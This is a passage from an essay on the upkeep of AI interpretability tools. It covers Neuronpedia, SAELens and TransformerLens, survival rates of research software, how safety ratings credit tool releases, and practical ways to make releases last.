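J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

In practice the weights mostly serve to discard bad clusters. The new lens also filters out irrelevant words and traces effects backwards using a more careful method borrowed from the R-lens, another variant that had appeared since July. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. They presented the work as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

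The J++ lens release includes code, fitted lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. The new lens still has one table per layer, so a program written for the J-lens can load it. Replacing an SAE would change every latent number, but both lenses produce lists of words from the same vocabulary, so researchers can rerun an old analysis and compare the two lists directly, as long as they record which lens produced each.

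The J-lens's successor came out only about three months after it did, but some researchers kept using the J-lens. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to help choose neurons for their safety experiments, alongside automatic descriptions and the passages that most activated each neuron. NLAs remain useful for describing an activation in full sentences, when an investigator is willing to use the extra computation and check the description.

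## Outside maintainers: Neuronpedia, SAELens and TransformerLens

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all put interpretability releases on Neuronpedia, a hosted viewer that none of them runs. Many of these releases also rely on two free code libraries from outside the companies. SAELens loads and trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and TransformerLens gives researchers the activations that SAEs take as input. A small number of people maintain all three projects, largely on grants and donations.

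### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of neuron examples. William Saunders, who had helped lead OpenAI's neuron explainer project, advised him informally. Lin then turned the site into a game in which players described what a neuron responded to. They submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

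The game helped with only one narrow research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024 under the direction of the SAE researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia became a service for researchers, with a page for each SAE latent, tools for steering models, and an API that lets programs use the same functions. In March 2025 Lin released the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data. The site covered 11 models at the time, and its home page listed 40 by October 2026.

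Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Decode Research as the operator and Lin as the primary contributor. Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor, handles money on the project's behalf. The home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund (a website where donors fund projects publicly) among the supporters, but gives no amounts. The list does not name Google or OpenAI, though it ends with "and others".

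Neuronpedia published eight posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, between January and 9 November 2026. The last announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. With these pages, Neuronpedia returned to cataloguing neurons after more than two years of concentrating on SAEs.

### SAELens

SAELens is Decode's library for SAEs. A late-2025 copy of its introductory page lists four maintainers: Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. By January 2026, Chanin seems to have been doing most of the development. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names only him as SAELens's active developer and describes SAELens and Neuronpedia as the same organisation.

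The two projects also raise money together through Decode's donation page, which takes contributions to "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" and lists Chanin as a donor. SAELens's code has moved from Bloom's personal account to Decode's. Neuronpedia's code was still in Lin's personal account in April 2026, when Ecosyste.ms counted 72 open issues.

That spring, SAELens gained a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features, which shows how many of them an SAE finds (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Decode also trained SAEs for newer models. In June, Lin and Chanin listed 14 recent additions to Neuronpedia and thanked Modal, a cloud computing company, for donating the computing power to train two of them (2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

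### TransformerLens

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains on the library's introductory page that doing independent research had left him extremely frustrated with the public tools for looking inside models. He based its core features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. Nanda later handed the library over, and Bryce Meyer became its main maintainer.

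In 2025 Meyer applied on Manifund for $10,000 to fund two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. He said that $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the application and funded the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

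Meyer then needed to step back, and in February 2026 Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, became primary maintainer. Larson had been contributing only since the previous autumn. Two months after taking over, he announced the library's biggest release in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) and gave Meyer much of the credit. It is unclear who, if anyone, pays for Larson's time.

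### One SAE from Google's files to Neuronpedia

Researchers comparing SAEs often use the one from the original Gemma Scope for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 16,384 latents. Google keeps its weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, in a repository called *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*. The files are sorted by layer, number of latents and average number of active latents. One folder for layer 4 has versions that average 14, 25, 46, 89 and 177 active latents.

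If Google removed these files, SAELens could no longer download them. Neuronpedia could still show the results it had already computed. The licence allows anyone to upload a copy, but SAELens's maintainers would then have to direct the library to the new address.

To load the SAE, a user gives SAELens two names, "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical" for the release and "layer_12/width_16k/canonical" for the SAE. The library finds the file, downloads it and converts it to its own format. If SAELens stopped working, a programmer could write new code to load this one SAE fairly quickly, because the file contains little more than the two tables of weights, the constants and the thresholds. But Google labels its files for use with SAELens, and many people wouldn't know how to load them any other way.

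The SAE also needs activations, which TransformerLens can record by running text through Gemma 2 2B. For each token, it records 2,304 numbers at "blocks.12.hook_resid_post", the residual stream just after layer 12. If TransformerLens stopped working, researchers could get the same numbers from NNsight or the model's ordinary code, both of which SAELens's documentation describes. The greater loss would be to existing projects that depend on it. A supporter of Meyer's Manifund application counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's researchers, Apollo Research and METR.

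The last step is the viewer. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lets visitors open any of the 16,384 latents and see the passages on which it is most active. In the test results it reports, the SAE explains 75% of the variance in the activations, and using its reconstruction in place of the original activations raises the model's prediction error from 2.94 to 3.05. Some pages, such as Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*, also give the exact folder of Google's weights that they describe.

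If Neuronpedia closed, people could still run the weights, but they would lose the labels and example passages, and every link from a published paper to a latent would break. Another group could rebuild the site, because Lin has released its code under a permissive licence and offers the data for download. The new host would need several terabytes of storage, and graphics cards for the site's tools that run a model live.

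### Keeping up with new models

For most of TransformerLens's history, its developers had to rewrite each new type of model inside the library. Researchers could then use the same analysis code on every supported model, but any difference between the rewritten model and the original could introduce errors. Larson says that support for new models fell behind the field and that requests for particular models accumulated.

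Version 3 keeps the original Hugging Face code for each model and adds an adapter, a piece of code that records where the attention, MLP and other parts are. One adapter covers a family of models with the same design. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to Meyer. Version 3 supported about 9,000 at release, from 48 families. Somebody still has to write and test an adapter for each new family, and Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapters.

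Tools that rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library have to keep up with its changes. In January 2026, the library had its first major release in five years. Its developers removed many old features and began publishing minor releases every week instead of every five weeks. *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the TransformerLens repository, includes a change that lets it work with both the old and new versions of Transformers.

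Neuronpedia had to solve the same problem for its live features. In January it was using NNsight to run several models, including Gemma 3. By August it had built its own software, which now runs all of the site's live work, according to Lin (2026) in *Introducing: interp-engine*. On one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes text over 40 times as fast as Transformers. This speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and accept longer inputs. While checking the results against other programs, Lin's team found and helped fix errors in some of those programs. But Neuronpedia, a small organisation, now has another complicated piece of software to update whenever a new model comes out. Lin expects to keep it updated because the site depends on it.

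### SAELens 6 and TransformerLens 3

The first full version of SAELens 6 came out on 14 July 2025, after nearly three months of test versions, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. Three more releases followed within four days. In its migration guide, the SAELens team listed the changes users had to make and apologised for the inconvenience.

The command for loading an SAE, the most widely used one, changed first. It used to return the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each latent was active, but now it returns only the SAE. Code written for the old form should still work, but it produces a warning. Google published Gemma Scope 2 five months after SAELens 6, but its instructions use the old form, so they rely on a compatibility feature that SAELens's maintainers may one day remove.

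People who train SAEs had more to change. The developers reorganised the settings and removed about a dozen, which made the library simpler for newcomers but stopped older scripts from working. They also changed some defaults. For JumpReLU SAEs, the starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01. The bandwidth, which controls how close a score must be to the threshold to affect it during training, rose from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who fixed an old script but relied on the defaults would get a different SAE from the same data, with no error message.

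TransformerLens 3 made a similar change to activations. The old loader adjusted a model's weights by default to make some analyses easier, and the new one doesn't. One of the adjustments, for models such as GPT-2, makes the numbers in each activation average zero. For example, an activation of (5, 1, 3), which has an average of 3, becomes (2, −2, 0). GPT-2 already subtracts the average before using these numbers, so the adjustment doesn't change its predictions.

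But an SAE may give a different answer. If a latent's score is the first number and its threshold is 3, the latent is off for the adjusted activation and on for the original. A researcher who trained an SAE with the old loader and runs it with the new one could get wrong results without noticing. TransformerLens's migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour and gives an extra command that restores the old adjustments.

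The new loader also no longer accepts the three settings that Lieberum and colleagues printed in the original Gemma Scope paper's instructions for Gemma 2. Their code can still use the old loader, but the next major version of TransformerLens will remove it, according to the library's *Model Tables*. For that version, Larson is also considering dropping the old names for points in a model, including the "hook_resid_post" names on Neuronpedia's pages.

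The old loader is already getting less attention. TransformerLens' *Contributing*, a guide for developers, warned in June 2026 that the loader's main tests were switched off because of a fault in the testing system, so changes to its internals were "essentially untested" at that level. SAELens's documentation still recommends the old loader for GPT-2 and Gemma 2, because it has more mature support for SAEs, and recommends the new one for Gemma 3, which the old loader does not support. People who use the original Gemma Scope in the recommended way are therefore relying on code that TransformerLens plans to remove. They can keep old copies of both libraries, but they will eventually need to adapt their work or maintain the old software themselves.

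### Converting each developer's files

Developers store SAEs in different formats, and SAELens needs code to read each one. *Sae-lens*, the security company Safety's copy of the library's change log, lists the work that the original Gemma Scope required. Contributors improved the code for loading Google's files, added the list of default SAEs, wrote a clearer error message for mistyped names, and dealt with what they called "weirdness" in the format of some attention activations.

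SAELens's own format has also changed. In September 2025, its maintainers fixed how the library converts TopK SAEs saved with earlier versions (SAELens release log, 2025). Researchers with files in an unsupported format can write their own converters, and the maintainers ask them to contribute good ones to the library. AI developers could save the maintainers much of this work by publishing files in a format that SAELens already reads.

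### The cost of hosting a release

For the original Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia planned to make 40 million pages, one per latent, and have a language model write a label for each. After generating about 20% of the pages, Decode asked on Manifund for a grant to cover only the computing costs. Nanda, whose team had trained the SAEs, suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. Lin kept the description short at first in case Google DeepMind did not want the details to be public, then added more when a Manifund employee asked for greater transparency. Decode didn't mention any money from Google in the request. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described the demonstration as "courtesy of Neuronpedia".

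Hosting Gemma Scope 2 was a larger job, with more than 64 million latents. In late January 2026, more than a month after the weights came out, Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some models and hoped to finish by 14 February. Some gaps remained in July 2026 or later, when Neuronpedia's page for one transcoder, *gemma-3-4b-it · 26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k*, listed the correct Google folder but displayed "No Configuration Found" in place of the settings.

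OpenAI's sparse models needed custom work because they differ from ordinary language models. Lin and colleagues made a new type of page because both positive and negative activations carry meaning in these models. The models were trained only on Python code, and the usual labelling method produced vague descriptions such as "snippets of code". Neuronpedia therefore developed a new method for labelling Python and simplified an existing dataset to remove words outside the models' vocabulary. Lin and colleagues warned that the results were not yet fully validated and that researchers should use them with caution.

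Neuronpedia can't afford to run every model live. In June 2026 it was running more than 20 and asked users to vote on which mattered most to them. People could still browse older releases, such as Bloom's *Initial Gemma-2B SAEs*, but had to ask the Neuronpedia team to enable testing on new text. The same restriction applied to a newer release, Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4.

### Who pays, and who could take over

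Outside hosting has helped releases outlast their developers' interest in them. In October 2026 Neuronpedia still listed one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the team that made it. It also still featured the original Gemma Scope, although Google DeepMind had deprioritised the research and published a successor. Neuronpedia serves many developers and universities, so unlike Lucent it doesn't depend on interest in a single developer's tool.

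The arrangement also saves developers money. Meyer had to ask the public for the $30,000 he wanted for TransformerLens, a small sum for a large AI company. Callum McDougall, who later led Gemma Scope 2, supported the application and called maintaining such libraries "a neglected and difficult task".

Lin gave a similar account of Neuronpedia's limits in 2025. Each new collaboration took engineering time and time to check the work with the researchers, which he wrote did not "scale well". He released the code partly so that researchers could build the parts they understood best, although he expected his own team to keep doing most of the work in the near term. Preparing the release took about two months, during which the team paused most other major changes.

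The projects also depend on the same few people. Chanin develops SAELens, co-writes Neuronpedia's updates, trained many of the SAEs on the site and has worked on circuit-tracer. If he stopped, Neuronpedia would lose expertise and SAELens would lose its most active developer. A funding shortfall at Decode could also affect both Neuronpedia and SAELens at once. TransformerLens is separate, but Nanda created it, helped to fund it and also supported Decode's request for computing funds.

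The move from Meyer to Larson shows that a project can survive losing its main maintainer, though Lucid did not. It helped that Meyer introduced Larson to the project, worked alongside him for several months and answered questions while he finished version 3. A developer that relies on one of these libraries could help by paying a second maintainer before the first one leaves.

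## How much credit a release deserves as a lasting contribution

Most research software stops changing within a few years of its release, so the histories of Lucid and Transformer Debugger are fairly ordinary. It would be unfair to expect every release to last ten years, but a company should not get credit for a permanent contribution each time it publishes a tool.

### How often research software goes quiet

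The closest comparison is with robustness tools, which test how well a machine-learning model performs on noisy or deliberately misleading inputs. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues studied 28 of them on GitHub in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). They counted a tool as inactive if nobody had changed its main code for 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had made it read-only.

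Nobody knows yet how long the active tools will last, so a simple average of lifespans would be misleading. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of tools that survive each point where one goes quiet:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of tools under observation just before that point, and d is the number that go quiet. Suppose there are four tools. One goes quiet after a year, so the estimated share still active falls to 3/4. Another is two years old and still active, so it leaves the calculation at that point without counting as a failure. One of the remaining two goes quiet after three years, and the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5%.

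An estimated 92% of the real tools were still active after one year and 30% after five, and the median time to inactivity was 3.4 years. A tool counted as inactive only after 180 days without a change, so the last change to a typical tool came about half a year before the 3.4-year mark.

Company backing made little visible difference to whether a tool was still being changed. The paper lists seven of the tools as coming from industry, although a percentage in its text implies five. Three of those seven had been changed in 2025, compared with eight of the 20 academic tools. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage. *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) found that projects owned by organisations survived slightly longer than those owned by individuals.

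Code that accompanies AI papers seems to stop being updated at least as often. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Zhang, 2019) examined 1,798 repositories and found that only 20% had changed in the previous 90 days. About 44% had fewer than ten changes in their whole history, which suggests that many researchers uploaded their code once and then stopped working on it.

It is harder to give a rate for published models. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, sorted more than 380,000 models into high- and low-maintenance groups, using measures such as how often the files changed and how many people contributed. But the method would produce two groups even if every model were well maintained, so developers haven't necessarily abandoned the models in the low-maintenance group.

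Developers abandon widely used software less often. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites one study of 1,127 repositories, more than half of which became inactive within four years, and another of widely used packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index, which found that developers abandoned only 15% within six years. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues found that 16% of 1,932 popular GitHub projects had at some point lost all their core developers. They had left out projects already labelled as unmaintained, so the true share was probably higher.

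### Meta's and Google's other tools

Meta and Google have also released interpretability tools that don't use SAEs. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta released as the LLM Transparency Tool. It draws the parts of a language model that mattered most for one prediction. A user can click on a connection to see which attention head was responsible, or on an MLP block to see which neurons contributed. At release, the tool supported GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Llama 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. It gets activations through TransformerLens, so changes to that library could break it.

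Captum, another Meta tool, is a library of methods for finding out which parts of an input affected a model's output. One of them, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline b, such as a blank image:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the straight line from b to x

Suppose the model computes F(x) = x², the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient, 2x, rises steadily from 0 to 4, so its average is 2. Multiplying that average by the change in input, also 2, gives an attribution of 4, which equals the change in output. With several inputs, the attributions should add up to the total change, and Captum reports any discrepancy so that users can judge how accurate the calculation is. The method works on any model that provides gradients and needs no trained add-on, so a new model doesn't make it obsolete.

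Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is an interactive program for exploring a model's behaviour. The project page from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, says the tool can be used to find the kinds of examples on which a model performs poorly. LIT accepts text, images and tables and works with models from different software frameworks. When LIT launched, Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* said that work on the tool had "just started" and that more features would follow.

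The table compares these tools with four from earlier sections:

| Tool | Developer | Last recorded activity | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySvelte | Anthropic | Read-only since 23 December 2021 | December 2021 |
| Lucid | Google | Last code change in February 2023, read-only since 10 April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Transformer Debugger | OpenAI | Last code push on 4 June 2024 | April 2025 |
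| LIT | Google | Version 1.3 on 22 October 2024, with 1.3.1 still the latest | July 2026 |
| LLM Transparency Tool | Meta | Last change "1 year ago" | May 2026 |
| Sparse autoencoder code | OpenAI | Last change about a year earlier | Spring 2026 |
| Captum | Meta | Version 0.9.0 available | July 2026 |

The records date from different times, so the table can't rank the tools precisely. The figure for the LLM Transparency Tool comes from SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool*, which appears to round to whole years, so the last change could have been made any time from mid-2024 to mid-2025. SourceForge (2024) gives the date of LIT's version 1.3, and CERN's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, a page on the physics laboratory's package index, shows the next version. A package index lists only finished releases, so LIT's developers may have changed the code since version 1.3.1.

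Captum has the best record of the seven. Its first version came out in 2019. Anaconda's download page, *captum*, lists ten versions from 0.1.0 to 0.8.0, and PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* offers an eleventh, 0.9.0. It probably helps that Captum's methods apply to ordinary machine-learning work in many industries, while only a small group of researchers needs a circuit viewer for GPT-2.

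### Why a quiet repository may be finished

Some software stops changing because it already does what its developer wanted. A developer quoted in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) objected to the idea that every project needs constant updates. He said his own project "works great and needs no updates", because the tools it relied on hardly ever changed.

The number of projects counted as abandoned also depends heavily on how long a silence counts as abandonment. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) applied different limits to the same 18,030 scientific software projects. All of them counted as abandoned with a limit of one month, but only 8,010 did with a limit of 36 months.

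They then looked more closely at 750 projects that had gone quiet and later become active again. In about half, the public record didn't show why work had stopped. Among the rest, 156 had reached a planned set of features or a milestone, and only 29 had stopped because the research was complete. The most common outcome, in 32% of cases, was a recovery followed by another decline, and 11.5% of the apparent revivals were only automated changes or a single burst of activity. The sample favoured popular projects, so these percentages may not apply to scientific software in general.

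A public repository can also stop receiving updates while work on the code continues elsewhere. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) notes that researchers may publish a copy of their code and keep maintaining the original privately. This could easily happen at an AI company, where staff use internal versions of their tools on models that outsiders can't access.

A file of SAE weights can reasonably be considered finished on the day it comes out. Transformer Debugger is harder to describe that way, because users had reported faults that nobody had resolved. Most interpretability code also relies on libraries that change every few weeks, so it may need updates to keep working. Installing a tool on a clean machine, running its main example and checking whether anyone has answered recent fault reports is a better test of its condition than the date of its last change.

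### How safety ratings count releases

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent rating of AI companies' safety work. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades.

Tool releases count under "Technical AI Safety Research", which lists each company's publications on extreme risks. The list includes weights, tools, code and data, but the institute notes that companies almost always publish these as part of a paper. For 2023 to May 2026, the list has 46 items from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

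The definition doesn't include upkeep, so a tool that broke within a year counts as much as one that people still use, and a company loses no credit when it stops answering users. A large set of SAEs that took months to train can also count the same as a short paper with no code.

A separate heading, "Supporting External Safety Research", seems a more natural place for tools made for outsiders. It covers mentoring, funding and special access to models, but it doesn't mention upkeep either. Google DeepMind's entry lists a mentoring programme and a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but neither Gemma Scope suite. Yet the entries for companies such as Alibaba and Mistral describe their openly published models as giving researchers "de facto deep access". By that reasoning, published SAEs should count too, since they let outsiders do research they couldn't otherwise afford.

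Nobody can calculate how much a release raises a company's grade, because both headings belong to a group of four, "Existential Safety", which reviewers grade as a whole using their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, so long publication lists evidently didn't earn high grades by themselves.

Reviewers rating a release could check its upkeep with little extra work. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that companies using robustness tools as evidence of safety should record each tool's exact version, maintenance status and required software, along with the date of the check. Recording the same details for interpretability tools would let reviewers distinguish a working release from a broken one.

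### Do released weights keep their value?

The strongest reason to credit a release permanently is that trained weights don't decay, so an SAE file that is intact today will contain the same numbers in 2040. Developers also have little reason to change it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a finding that, as models on Hugging Face age, changes to their weights become less common relative to changes to documentation and settings.

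That finding also supports the main objection, because the weights may be finished, but people have to keep updating the material around them, such as the loading instructions that depend on TransformerLens. Still, a competent programmer can replace a loader, while replacing lost weights means paying to train again. Preserving the files therefore deserves some lasting credit, even if they become less convenient to use.

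A more serious problem is that new models replace the ones the weights describe. A release can therefore lose much of its value within a year or two for anyone who wants to study current models, even if it has no technical faults.

Old models remain useful for other purposes. Cammarata's team could re-examine neuron 4e:55 in 2026 only because the original InceptionV1 weights had survived. Researchers also benefit from testing new methods on the model that earlier papers used, and most of the recent papers using the original Gemma Scope did roughly that. How much value a release loses as its model ages therefore depends on what people want from it. A company that says its tools will help outsiders audit current AI systems has to keep releasing new ones, but it doesn't need to update a release meant as a standard test case.

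### Who bears the loss when a developer changes course

Free tools can influence what outsiders study. In autumn 2024, a doctoral student interested in interpretability could download hundreds of SAEs for free. Most alternatives would have required more preparation, and a release from a leading laboratory also suggested that the subject was promising. By the following March, the laboratory had deprioritised its own SAE research and said that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

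When that happened, Google DeepMind could move its researchers to new projects and keep paying them, but a student halfway through a thesis on SAEs might have had to continue with an unfashionable topic or give up a year's work. Software developers face a similar problem when a package they rely on loses its maintainers. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* cites evidence that many projects fail to respond effectively.

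The best reply is that outsiders made their own choices and got something valuable for free. Google DeepMind paid for the training, so it also stood to lose a great deal if the research disappointed. Without the release, outsiders who wanted to study SAEs on a model of that size would have had to pay for the training themselves or take the company's word for the results. The release gave O'Neill and colleagues, for example, a ready-made baseline for their medical SAEs. Skills such as collecting activations and designing fair comparisons also remain useful after a method goes out of fashion.

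This reply is persuasive if the developer is open about its doubts. Outsiders can't make an informed choice if a company knows about disappointing results but describes only its hopes. Google DeepMind's technical announcement of Gemma Scope 2 mentioned that the team had deprioritised SAE research, but the company's blog post, which more newcomers probably read, did not. A sentence or two there would have let readers decide how much time to risk. It's hard to say how much work outsiders have lost, because people rarely publish accounts of projects they regret starting.

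### What a negative result is worth

A developer can also help outsiders by publishing evidence that its approach didn't work. Suppose ten research groups each plan to spend three months testing whether SAEs detect harmful requests better than linear probes. If one group publishes a careful negative result first, the other nine can save up to 27 months of work in total. They may also learn why the method failed and choose a better question.

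The 2020 work on InceptionV1 left out such evidence, so readers had to wait six years to learn that its best-known circuit was the only one of its kind the team had seen.

However, a negative result from a respected laboratory may discourage work that would have succeeded. Google DeepMind tested one concept on one model, and its SAEs may have been poor. A researcher with a better training method might have read the March 2025 post and moved to another subject. Funders might have done the same without reading the details.

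Google DeepMind reduced this danger by describing the data, listing possible faults in the experiment and saying that others should continue some SAE research. The SAEs were public, so sceptics could also test them on other tasks. Google DeepMind deserves more credit for this than if it had only said that SAEs had failed. Its approach also helped users more than OpenAI's silence about Transformer Debugger, which left them to guess whether the method had disappointed its developers or the developers had just moved to other jobs.

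A negative result is no substitute for upkeep, because someone may read it, decide that SAEs still suit their project, and need the files to load.

### Five short-lived tools or two long-lived ones

Counting releases favours companies that publish often. One alternative is to count tool-years, the number of years for which each tool remains usable, added together. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose company A releases five tools that each work for one year, while company B releases two that each work for four:

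company A: 5 × 1 = 5 tool-years

company B: 2 × 4 = 8 tool-years

A simple count puts company A ahead by five to two, but by tool-years company B is ahead.

That measure still doesn't account for how much people used the tools. Suppose 40 research groups used each of company A's tools and 10 used each of company B's. Multiplying by the number of groups gives 5 × 1 × 40 = 200 group-years for A and 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 for B, so A is ahead again.

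Usage figures are difficult to interpret. In early 2026, Anaconda listed 226,214 downloads of Captum 0.6.0 and 4,570 of version 0.3.0. The newer version probably had more users, but one automated system can download a package thousands of times, and many people get Captum from other sites.

Even accurate usage figures would leave out some of what matters. A tool that 40 groups used for research that led nowhere would score higher than one that helped a single group find a dangerous fault in an AI system. The figures also don't account for what users would have done without the tool. A library with three good competitors saves people less effort than the only available SAEs for a model.

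People can also disagree about whether a tool is "usable". Lucid stopped being easy to use when Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, but an expert can still run it in an old software environment. A rating based on tool-years would need a fixed test, such as whether a competent newcomer can run the main example within an hour. Tool-years would work best as a correction to simple counts, alongside a description of who used each tool and what they achieved.

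### What would make releases last longer

The easiest way to improve a release is to say how long support will last. Anthropic already labels some of its code as unmaintained, which is more helpful than saying nothing, but users of maintained tools would also benefit from an end date. A notice could promise, for example, that staff will answer bug reports for two years and then make the repository read-only. The developer would need to set aside staff time to keep that promise.

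Captum's developers gave users some warning before retiring Captum Insights, one of its components, and kept the old code available. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, the notes for version 0.8.0 announced that the next major release would deprecate the component. Captum's current page says that support has ended and directs people to the old version for the code.

Keeping copies in more than one place also protects a release if its repository disappears. Several of the AI-paper repositories disappeared within a month while Zhang was collecting them. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) found that projects on a single hosting service were 3.3 times as likely to be abandoned as those on several. Extra copies probably don't explain the whole difference, since developers who make them may also look after their projects better.

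Storage is fairly cheap even for a large release. Gemma Scope 2 has more than a trillion parameters, which would need at least 4 terabytes at four bytes each. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 4 terabytes would cost $80 a month, or $960 a year. Downloads could cost more than storage if many people wanted the complete set.

Developers can keep code working for longer by pinning versions, which means recording the exact version of every library the code needs. Better still, they can provide a container, which packages most of the software environment. Zhang found that only 5.1% of the AI-paper repositories contained a file for building a container or a similar environment. Meta's LLM Transparency Tool provides both kinds of file, so a user has a reasonable chance of running it despite later changes to TransformerLens.

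Preparing these files might take a developer an afternoon, but they don't solve every problem. When Zhang tried to run some of the most popular repositories, one had good instructions but needed a dataset that was temporarily unavailable from Google Drive. An old environment can also contain security faults or fail on new hardware. A container is good for reproducing an old result, but someone who wants to combine the tool with current software will still have to update the tool.

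Training code helps most when a new model comes out, because outsiders can use the original code and settings to train a replacement tool without waiting for the developer. The compute required depends mainly on the method. A usable Jacobian lens needs only about 100 short passages, while Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, training one SAE for every layer of a 26-layer model would take 13 days on a single card. A suite like Gemma Scope 2 would take far more compute, so for the largest releases, training code is useful only to groups that have a large budget or are willing to reproduce a small part.

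The most expensive practice is a funded handover, in which a developer pays someone to take over a tool before its own staff leave. Bryce Meyer requested $10,000 to work on TransformerLens for two months, which is a rate of $60,000 a year. That is more than 60 times the storage estimate for Gemma Scope 2, but a small fraction of the cost of training such a suite.

New maintainers sometimes rescue a project without this kind of help. Of the 315 projects in Avelino and colleagues' study that had lost all their core developers, 128 (41%) survived because somebody new took over. One person was enough in 86% of these rescues. Most of the new maintainers took on the work because they used the software themselves, and their main difficulties were finding the time and getting permission to change the original repository. Lucid had a willing contributor in 2023 but nobody who would merge the work.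 A developer could avoid that outcome with almost no effort by giving a trusted outsider permission to merge changes before it stops monitoring the repository.

IBM went further with its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the 28 tools in Owotogbe and colleagues' study. In June 2020, IBM gave the toolbox to a foundation for AI software run by the Linux Foundation, which promoted it to its most mature category in February 2022. The toolbox was still receiving changes in 2025, eight years after the first one, and 109 people had contributed. It was already popular before the handover, so the foundation doesn't explain all of its survival. A foundation can't guarantee that anyone will do the work, but it gives contributors a place to continue if the original company loses interest.
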